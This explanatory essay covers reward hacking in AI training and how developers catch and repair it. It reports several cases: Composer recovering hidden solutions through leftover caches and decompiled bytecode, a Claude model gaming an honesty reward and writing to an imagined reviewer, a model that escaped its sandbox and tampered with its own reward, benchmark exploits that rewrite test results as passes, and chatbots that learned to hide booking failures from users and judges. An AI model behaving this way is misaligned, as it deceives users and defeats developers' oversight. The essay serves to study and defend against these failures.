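Cursor overstates the other half of its argument, that nothing exposes a model that cheats in simulation, and its own later work provides a counterexample. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes a model trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor. In one kind of task, an agent removes a feature from a working program, and Composer has to write that feature again. The program's tests determine the reward.

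Composer found ways to recover the code it was supposed to write. In one task, it found a leftover cache from a type checker (a tool that checks code for certain errors), worked out the file's format, and recovered the signature of a deleted function. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a program, to reconstruct the interface of an outside library. No users were involved, and Cursor used AI monitoring tools to find and diagnose both problems.

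Staff had also watched for odd behaviour while training the previous version. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the model began to leave long chains of reasoning in code comments and sometimes used no tool except the terminal. The team added rewards for particular behaviours as such problems appeared.

In February 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, had started addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). It had apparently picked up the habit from tasks that did mention one. It also gamed a reward meant to encourage honesty by adding excessive disclaimers. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks that had taught these habits, and resumed from an earlier saved version.

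Developers can catch cheating in simulation, but they have to look for it, whereas users complain without being asked. Looking also takes staff time. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments (tasks together with their scoring) faster than it could vet them, and staff had to judge each one that automated checks flagged. In April, it froze all changes to its environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as reward hacks, broken tasks and faulty settings, and returned them to use only after fixing them. Even so, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer.

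To find out what happens when exploits are not repaired, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real environments known to be hackable. In simulated tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox (the closed environment meant to contain it), attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models did not misbehave as much. Training only on hackable tasks is an extreme case, but the result suggests that unrepaired exploits can do more damage than inflating a score.

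### Patching a benchmark

Users take no part in a benchmark, so its developers can't rely on user complaints to reveal exploits, but they can test it with deliberate attacks. Wang, Li and colleagues paired BenchJack, their auditing agent, with a coding agent that defends the benchmark. BenchJack writes a working exploit, the defender studies it and patches the benchmark, and BenchJack attacks the patched version. This repeats until BenchJack can't find another exploit or the remaining flaws would require a redesign.

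According to Wang and colleagues, one round of patching cut the success rate of the known exploits to almost zero. But when BenchJack searched for new exploits, only four of the patched benchmarks had lost more than half of their hackable tasks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, which tests work in a command line, were still highly exploitable. A developer who tested only the old exploits would have concluded that these benchmarks were fixed.

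AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro held up better. After up to three rounds, their share of hackable tasks fell from nearly 100% (somewhat less for AgentBench) to under 10%. It reached zero on WebArena, which tests web browsing, and OSWorld, which tests desktop computer use.

Benchmarks that stayed secure tended to be designed from the start to isolate the agent from the scoring software, score in a fully predictable way and read results in a strict format. Where the agent and the scorer run in the same process, a patch can block one method of interference but leaves the agent with access to the scorer. On SWE-bench Verified, the original exploit was a nine-line file, loaded automatically by the testing software, that rewrites every test result as a pass. Deleting that file before scoring would stop this exploit, but submitted code could still affect the tests that run alongside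 it in other ways.

A score of zero means only that BenchJack found no exploit, and a stronger attacker might find one. Claude Code played both attacker and defender, so the two may share blind spots. Still, the loop has an advantage over live feedback because it can find exploits before any model trains on the tasks or the result harms any customer. Wang and colleagues also offer benchmark designers a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions, including whether they have tried to cheat the benchmark before releasing it.

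Patches to a benchmark also have to reach everyone who runs it. Jain found that Claude Opus 4.8 searched the project history for fixes in 9% of its attempts at SWE-Bench Pro. The maintainers of SWE-bench had already removed later history from their own environments, but Cursor's copies were made before that change.

A live product is easier to repair than a static benchmark in that the company controls the only copy of its reward function and can change it for everyone at once. Jain warns that even when a benchmark's answers are sealed off, a model that recognises the test may change its behaviour in ways unrelated to looking them up.

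### Remedies that left the harm in place

A developer who finds an exploit may not be able to remove it. Williams and colleagues knew that their chatbots had learned to exploit simulated users, and they tried two obvious remedies.

They first mixed examples of safe behaviour from two public collections into each round of training. This helped little, even when the safety examples made up 75% of the data, possibly because most of them were about other requests. Hillel and colleagues suggested a similar reason for why honest ratings failed to dilute poisoned ones. The remedy also made the problem harder to find, because it still raised scores on standard tests.

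The other remedy was to have an AI judge, GPT-4o mini, veto harmful conversations before the model trained on them. An outside judge has no wish for flattery, so it should recognise that encouraging an addict is wrong even when the addict approves. Williams and colleagues tried four versions:

- The judge received a general instruction to identify harm.
- It received a written set of principles to apply.
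- It rated harm from 1 to 5, and the researchers removed any conversation rated above 2.
- It used the general instruction, but the researchers trained the model against the vetoed conversations instead of just discarding them.

Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly the best. The fourth version resembles Cursor's repair for broken tool calls, where penalizing the bad examples worked better than discarding them. That approach was not enough here, perhaps because a judge has to decide what counts as harm, while software can verify with certainty whether a tool call is valid.

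In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from claiming that it had made bookings when it hadn't, but the model instead learned to talk users out of booking. This kept users from hearing about the error, and to the judge, the model seemed only to be suggesting that they reconsider. This is arguably worse for the developer, because a traveller would eventually discover a false booking but might never suspect the advice.

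The judge removed much of the openly harmful material from the therapy and political conversations, but the models still learned to behave harmfully after training only on borderline cases that the judge classified as harmless. If users prefer the more harmful of two acceptable replies, training can make the model more harmful than any single example it learned from.

More generally, penalising only the misbehaviour that a monitor detects can teach a model to conceal it instead of giving it up.

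These experiments used small models and an old judge, so a current judge might catch more of the subtle cases. Williams and colleagues also found that a judge could help detect overt harm after training if it read conversations like the training data. Usually only the developer can do this, because outsiders don't have that data.

### Choosing a repair

A developer can correct the data, change the reward or lower its weight, add a test, or return to an earlier version. The choice depends largely on how well the developer understands the cause.

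Correcting the data is the most precise fix when the reward is sound but some examples are missing or mislabeled, as with Composer's broken tool calls. It does not fix an exploit that users approve of, such as GPT-4o's flattery, because every thumbs up for a flattering answer could accurately reflect what the user thought.

Changing the reward deals with such cases directly, but every new term is a new thing to exploit, as the disclaimers in Claude's training show. Its exact form matters too. Cursor wants Composer to be quick without giving up on hard problems, so the penalty for effort in Composer 2 rises more and more slowly:

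penalty = ((1 + kx)^(1 − q) − 1) / (k(1 − q))

Here x is a weighted total of the text, tool calls and turns that the model used, and k and q set the shape of the curve. With k = 1 and q = 0.5, the first three units of effort add 2 points to the penalty, while three more after the 99th add only 0.3. Users notice a small delay when they are waiting for a simple edit, but barely notice one after handing over a long job.

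Researchers have also tried to automate the repair of a reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the developer's original reward and learn a correction to add to it:

repaired reward = original reward + correction

Self-driving cars rewarded for high average speed could learn to block motorway on-ramps so that traffic already on the road moves faster. One method for correcting such a reward trains a system on it, then asks a person to compare the system's behaviour with that of a trusted older system. Suppose blocking the ramps earns 60 points and letting cars merge earns 50, but the person prefers merging. The correction could add more than 10 points to merging or subtract more than 10 from blocking. The method favours subtracting, because most known cases of reward hacking involve rewarding bad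 behaviour too highly. Where the original reward already matches the person's preference, the method tries to leave it unchanged. It then trains the system again on the corrected reward and repeats the process.

On a set of tasks known for reward hacking, this method matched or beat the alternatives, including learning an entire reward function from preferences, and needed far fewer comparisons. But the tasks involved control rather than conversation, and a formula generated the preferences. If real people preferred the exploit, as many chatbot users prefer flattery, the method would learn to reward it even more.

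Another approach leaves the overall reward unchanged and corrects the step where the model made a mistake. In a session with hundreds of tool calls, a single call to a nonexistent tool hardly affects the final reward. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserts a short hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools, and calculates how the hint changes the model's probabilities for that turn. It then trains the model to respond the same way without the hint. This works only for mistakes that the developer can locate and describe. Cursor used it for problems such as coding style and communication, and does not say that it stopped the exploits in the synthetic tasks.

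Lowering a reward's weight requires less understanding of the exploit, but also gives up some of the benefit. In Meta's live test, the moderate version gave predicted Love reactions a third of the weight that the aggressive version did. It kept about 35% of the gain in Love reactions and 62% of the extra goodbyes, so the exploit shrank less than the benefit. The loss in helpfulness shrank the most, from 16% to 4%.

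Lowering the weight of an exploited reward may have no effect, depending on how training uses the rewards. Many methods have the model attempt a task several times and compare each reward with the group's average. Some then divide the difference by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four attempts all solve the task, and two of them earn a style bonus of 0.1. After the division, these two score +1 and the others −1. If the developer cuts the bonus to 0.01, the scores stay the same. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* explains that Composer 2's training leaves out the division because it greatly magnifies small differences in behaviour when every attempt is equally correct.

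### OpenAI's changes after GPT-4o

Adding a test changes which versions a developer releases. When OpenAI approved the GPT-4o update, most tests that could block a release concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured other problems, such as deception and false statements, but mainly to track progress. After withdrawing the update, it said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat problems with honesty, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a release.

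OpenAI's most important change may be its commitment to block releases based on indirect measurements or testers' impressions, even when A/B tests look good, as they did for GPT-4o. A new sycophancy test would catch a repeat of the same problem, but giving testers more authority could catch one that nobody has thought to measure. This depends on managers being willing to delay a popular product because a few colleagues feel uneasy about it.

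OpenAI also planned to improve its offline and A/B tests, and to let some users volunteer to try new versions early and comment on them. Volunteers could explain what a thumbs up leaves out, though they may like new features more than most users do. OpenAI made these commitments in May 2025, a few days after the withdrawal, so they are evidence of what it thought had gone wrong, but not of how well the changes worked.

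### Going back to an earlier version

Rolling back is the quickest way to remove an exploit from a model, and the developer doesn't need to know the cause. OpenAI took about a day to restore the earlier GPT-4o. Anthropic lost three days of training on Mythos Preview, which is a small loss if the alternative is to train a bad habit out of the finished model. But the earlier version may have a milder form of the same fault, as GPT-4o's did. A rollback also can't undo the effects of advice that users have already followed.

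If the developer then trains on the same reward, the exploit is likely to return, so Anthropic changed the tasks before resuming training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that developers can also penalise a language model during training for moving too far from a good earlier version. This penalty limits undiscovered exploits but also holds back real improvements.

A repair can look better in the developer's tests than in actual use. In a 2026 experiment, Anthropic had Claude devise methods for correcting alignment failures, and rejected those that damaged a limited set of abilities chosen in advance. The company warns that the accepted methods may have damaged other abilities, and that it did not check whether the improvements lasted through extensive further training on other tasks. Checking whether they last matters most for a product like Composer, which may go through several more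 rounds of training on the day of a repair.

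## Using benchmarks and user feedback together

Cursor can go through several versions of Composer in a day, so it can't wait for users to find the regressions in each one. Before release, it tests each version trained on users' reactions on CursorBench and other fixed benchmarks. A model should score lower on these benchmarks if it learns to please users without fixing their code, and it will earn less reward from live use if it solves the benchmark tasks but annoys people.

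Some faults may get past both benchmarks and user feedback. For example, when Composer learned to ask questions to avoid risky edits, Jackson and colleagues caught this behavior through monitoring and don't mention any drop in its benchmark scores. A check for significant regressions can also miss a slow decline. Suppose each version is 0.2 points worse than the last, and the developer treats any drop of less than 2 points as noise. Most versions will pass the check, but after 25 versions, or about five days at Cursor's pace, the model will be 5 points worse. Comparing each version with a fixed older one, as well as with its predecessor, would catch the decline.

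### CursorBench

Cursor made its own benchmark because scores on public ones only loosely matched how useful models were. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, the tasks come from real coding sessions by Cursor's engineers. In *How we compare model quality in Cursor*, Jain explains that the tool Cursor Blame traces committed code back to the request that produced it, so each task has a real request and a solution that someone kept. AI agents grade the answers, because a short request usually has more than one good solution.

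These tasks require more work than public ones and come with less explanation. The median task involves changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual. Its description is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks. In one task, an engineer complains that a program reports failure after three attempts even though the second and third succeeded. The agent gets the code and the production logs, which also contain unrelated warnings. It has to work out that a build tool caused the bug by producing code that doesn't clear an old error between attempts.

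The engineers who supplied the tasks may work differently from Cursor's customers. Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026), in *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, studied 4,782 agent sessions in JetBrains' code editors. In the third of sessions that had at least three user messages, people switched between activities such as asking questions, planning, reviewing and refactoring. Long sessions from three public collections had markedly different mixtures of activities, so Slinko and colleagues conclude that no single mixture is realistic for every product.

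Jain reports that CursorBench rankings follow Cursor's live measurements more closely than public benchmarks do. Cursor's own model, Composer 2, also does better against Claude Opus 4.6 on CursorBench, where it led 61.3% to 58.2%, than on SWE-bench Multilingual, where it trailed 73.7% to 75.8%. CursorBench may be better at measuring what Cursor's users need, or Composer 2 may have an advantage because Cursor trained it on tasks that resemble the test.

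Even realistic tasks get worse at separating good models from better ones as models improve and their scores approach 100%. According to *Working at the frontier*, a promotional article by Anthropic, Cursor's staff suspected cheating when Claude Fable 5 scored 72.9%, but they read its reasoning on the hardest tasks and concluded that it had really solved them. Cursor has since added longer tasks to its benchmark. On version 4.1, Cursor lists Google's Gemini 4 Neon first with 65.4%, while Claude Fable 5.2, a successor to Fable 5, has 61.3%.

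Private tasks can leak into training too, although the Composer 2 report states that using internal sessions completely avoids contamination. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* discloses that the company accidentally trained that model on an earlier copy of its own codebase, the source of many CursorBench tasks. Cursor didn't know how much this had helped, so it left the score out of the announcement. It also removed the data from future models' training data.

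### Weighted sums and constraints

A developer can also combine the two sources in the reward. The simplest way is a weighted sum, such as

reward = 0.7 × quality + 0.3 × approval

where the quality score comes from a test or from a model of annotators' judgements, and the approval score comes from users. With these weights, 10 extra points of approval make up for a loss of about 4 points of quality, however bad the answer already is. A constraint instead counts approval only when quality reaches a set minimum. In this invented example, the minimum is 80 out of 100.

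| Answer | Quality | Approval | Reward, weighted sum | Reward, with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct but plain | 90 | 40 | 75 | 75 |
| Flattering, with a serious error | 70 | 95 | 77.5 | 49 |
| Warm and nearly as good | 85 | 70 | 80.5 | 80.5 |

Under the weighted sum, the flattering answer beats the plain one because its higher approval outweighs a 20-point loss of quality. With the constraint, its approval doesn't count and it comes last. The warm answer wins under both rules, although its quality is 5 points below the plain one's. A constraint therefore lets a model give up some quality for approval, but only down to the minimum.

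When Meta trained its chatbot on predicted Love reactions, it used a linear mix of rewards, but Han and colleagues gave each reward model its own set of prompts instead of adding up several scores for each response. Responses to the prompts for Love reactions got no helpfulness score, so saying goodbye too early in them did not lower the model's reward for helpfulness. Han and colleagues suggest counting predicted Love reactions only when the helpfulness score is high, which they expect to permit a goodbye when the user is leaving but not in the middle of a conversation. They left the idea for future work.

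A constraint works only if bad answers get low quality scores. The AI judge that vetoed harmful conversations in the experiment by Williams and colleagues was a kind of constraint, and the chatbots learned harmful behaviour that the judge allowed. A strict minimum also makes small errors in the quality score matter more. In the example, an answer with 95 points of approval gets 55.3 if its quality score is 79 and 84.5 if it is 80. Training would strongly favour anything that raises the quality score to the minimum, including an exploit.

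### Stretching scarce ratings

Users of the OpenHands coding agent rated few of their sessions, so Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict satisfaction in the unrated sessions. It uses 15 features of a session, including the tone of the user's messages, signs of failure by the agent, and whether anyone pushed the code. If the researchers had simply treated these predictions as ratings, the model's errors would have distorted the result. They instead used prediction-powered inference, a method that corrects for those errors with the sessions that users did rate:

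estimate = average rating + λ × (average prediction for unrated sessions − average prediction for rated sessions)

Suppose users give 150 sessions an average of 4.10 stars. The model predicts an average of 3.90 for the same sessions and 3.80 for 3,000 unrated ones. With λ = 1, the estimate is 4.10 + (3.80 − 3.90) = 4.00. The model's predictions average 0.20 too low on the rated sessions, but this error cancels in the subtraction if it is the same on the unrated ones. The predicted average is 0.10 higher for the rated sessions than for the unrated ones, which suggests that the rated sessions happened to go slightly better than usual.

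λ depends on how well the predictions track real ratings. If the predictions don't track the ratings at all, λ is zero and the estimate is the ordinary average. To compare two versions of the agent, the researchers calculate an estimate for each and subtract one from the other.

Chen and colleagues report that the method made confidence intervals 39.5% narrower on average. Getting intervals that narrow from ratings alone would take about 2.7 times as many ratings. For the switch from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Sonnet, the interval for the change in ratings ran from −3.95% to 11.78% without the method and from 1.99% to 8.06% with it, so only the second interval excludes zero.

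This improvement is surprisingly large given how poor the predictions were. Even with unlimited unrated sessions, the method can shrink an interval to no less than √(1 − r²) of its original width, where r is the correlation between predictions and ratings. The model's correlation of 0.29 allows a reduction of at most about 4%, while a 39.5% reduction requires a correlation of about 0.8. One possible explanation is that the model learned from some of the same ratings that the researchers then used for the correction, which would make its predictions for those sessions look too accurate and the intervals too narrow. With a 4% reduction, the interval for the switch to Claude 4 Sonnet would still include zero.

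The method also assumes that rated and unrated sessions come from the same population. Users in both behaved similarly, apart from how many messages they sent, but people who behave alike may still feel differently. If users who don't leave ratings are half a star less satisfied than raters who behaved similarly, the estimate will be almost half a star too high, and the confidence interval won't reflect this. When comparing two versions, the error cancels only if it is equal for both, which it won't be if one version makes more people give up without complaining.

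### Simulated users

A benchmark with simulated users keeps the advantages of a fixed test and adds a conversation, which most benchmarks lack. But the users' reactions come from a language model imitating a person.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real people on τ-bench, where an agent handles requests from customers of an airline and a shop. In the study, 451 people and 31 simulators played the customers in the same 165 tasks. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The simulators gave more information at the start than people did and complained less when something went wrong. When GPT-4o played the customer, about 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's.

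More realistic instructions don't easily fix this. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in their study, some of its habits became more human, but its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulators were least reliable as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English, so an agent could pass the test and still serve those users badly.

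People also disagreed with τ-bench's automatic check, which compares the final state of a database with the expected one. They judged 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful, and 33% of those that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Either judgment can be wrong, since a customer can't see the database and may not know that the agent changed the wrong order, and the check may reject an acceptable solution that its designers didn't expect.

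Developers need to tell good simulators from bad ones, but existing methods are unreliable. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten kinds of fault in simulators, such as approving broken work, pursuing the wrong goal or favouring one agent. Of four existing methods, two detected six faults each, one detected five and one detected none. None detected the favouritism, although it changed how the agents ranked. Some overall scores were higher for simulators instructed to accept broken work. The researchers' own method detected all ten faults, but they designed it in response to these gaps, so new kinds of fault would be a tougher test.

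Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend improving a simulator with one set of human conversations and checking it with another. Developers can then use simulators to compare many agents, and repeat a smaller selection of tasks with people to see whether the ranking holds.

### Tests from production traffic

Developers can also turn real users' requests into a fixed benchmark. *REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta does this for a coding assistant. Meta uses the benchmark because A/B tests take weeks and may give users a worse product in the meantime. The system takes the exact request a programmer typed, the code change that resulted, and tests that fail without the change. It undoes the change in the current codebase and gives the assistant only the request. The assistant passes if the tests pass afterwards.

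This process reduced tens of thousands of code changes to 132 tasks. It keeps only real conversations with a single request and a resulting change good enough to merge, so the benchmark leaves out long conversations and work that the assistant did too badly for anyone to keep. It also excludes requests that tests can't judge, such as those for explanations or documentation. Five models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of the tasks. The top three were within about one point of each other, and Jha and colleagues warn against choosing between models on such a small difference.

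Two other projects cover longer tasks. *SWE-Together* reconstructs tasks from coding sessions and adds a simulated user, so its results depend on how realistic that user is. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) combines requirements from several related sessions into one complete description. The description covers the whole job, but the agent no longer has to discover what the user wants along the way.

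Answers can leak from production data as well. Some requests to Meta's assistant named the code change that solved the problem. An agent could look up that change with internal tools, so the system removes those requests. Meta also has to replace old tasks regularly, because a change becomes harder to undo as the code around it develops. New tasks are less likely to have appeared in training data, but scores from different months are comparable only if someone reruns the older models on the new tasks.

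OpenAI uses past conversations to predict how a new model will misbehave. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes the method, which removes the old model's response from a recent conversation and has the new model write another. Automated graders then check the new responses for problems such as lying about using a tool. In a study of about 1.3 million conversations, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5 (for example, predicting 15 cases per 100,000 messages when there were 10), and a few forecasts were much further off.

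GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly all conventional benchmark tasks. A model is therefore less likely to behave well in a replayed conversation only because it recognises a test.

A replay preserves everything the user wrote before the response but can't include the user's reaction to the new one. Because the user can't reward flattery with a thumbs up, replays are a useful check on a model trained on approval, provided that the graders look for flattery. But replays can't show whether people will like the new model or start using it differently, and they miss failures too rare to appear in the sample.

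### Keeping the check independent

All these combinations depend on the checking score making different errors from the training score. Suppose one check misses 20% of exploits, and the developer adds another that also misses 20%. If their errors are independent, 4% of exploits will get past both. If they miss the same exploits, 20% will still get through. A simulated user who approves of broken work is therefore a poor check on a model trained on feedback from real users who do the same. Running the code is a better check because it fails in different ways.

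Meta's Love classifier can't independently check a model trained to score well on it, because a model that has learned that the classifier gives goodbyes high scores would score especially well. Han and colleagues recommend using the classifier both as a reward and to screen new versions, and they advise combining it with separate checks of helpfulness, factual accuracy, instruction following and safety.

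Developers can also end up optimizing for a check that isn't part of the reward. Suppose a check correctly rejects a bad version 90% of the time. If a developer makes a trivial change after each rejection and tries again, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten equally bad versions will pass, assuming the results are independent. Cursor tracks CursorBench scores during training and uses them to promote its models, so its staff have reasons to prefer whatever raises them. Adding new tasks reduces this problem, as does keeping a separate set of tasks that nobody uses to choose between versions.

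Developers can test a pre-release check against what happens after release. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.4 by recording its forecasts for 20 kinds of bad behaviour in advance, then counting them in real conversations. At Cursor, Jain and colleagues use live experiments to look for versions that score well with offline graders but work less well for programmers.
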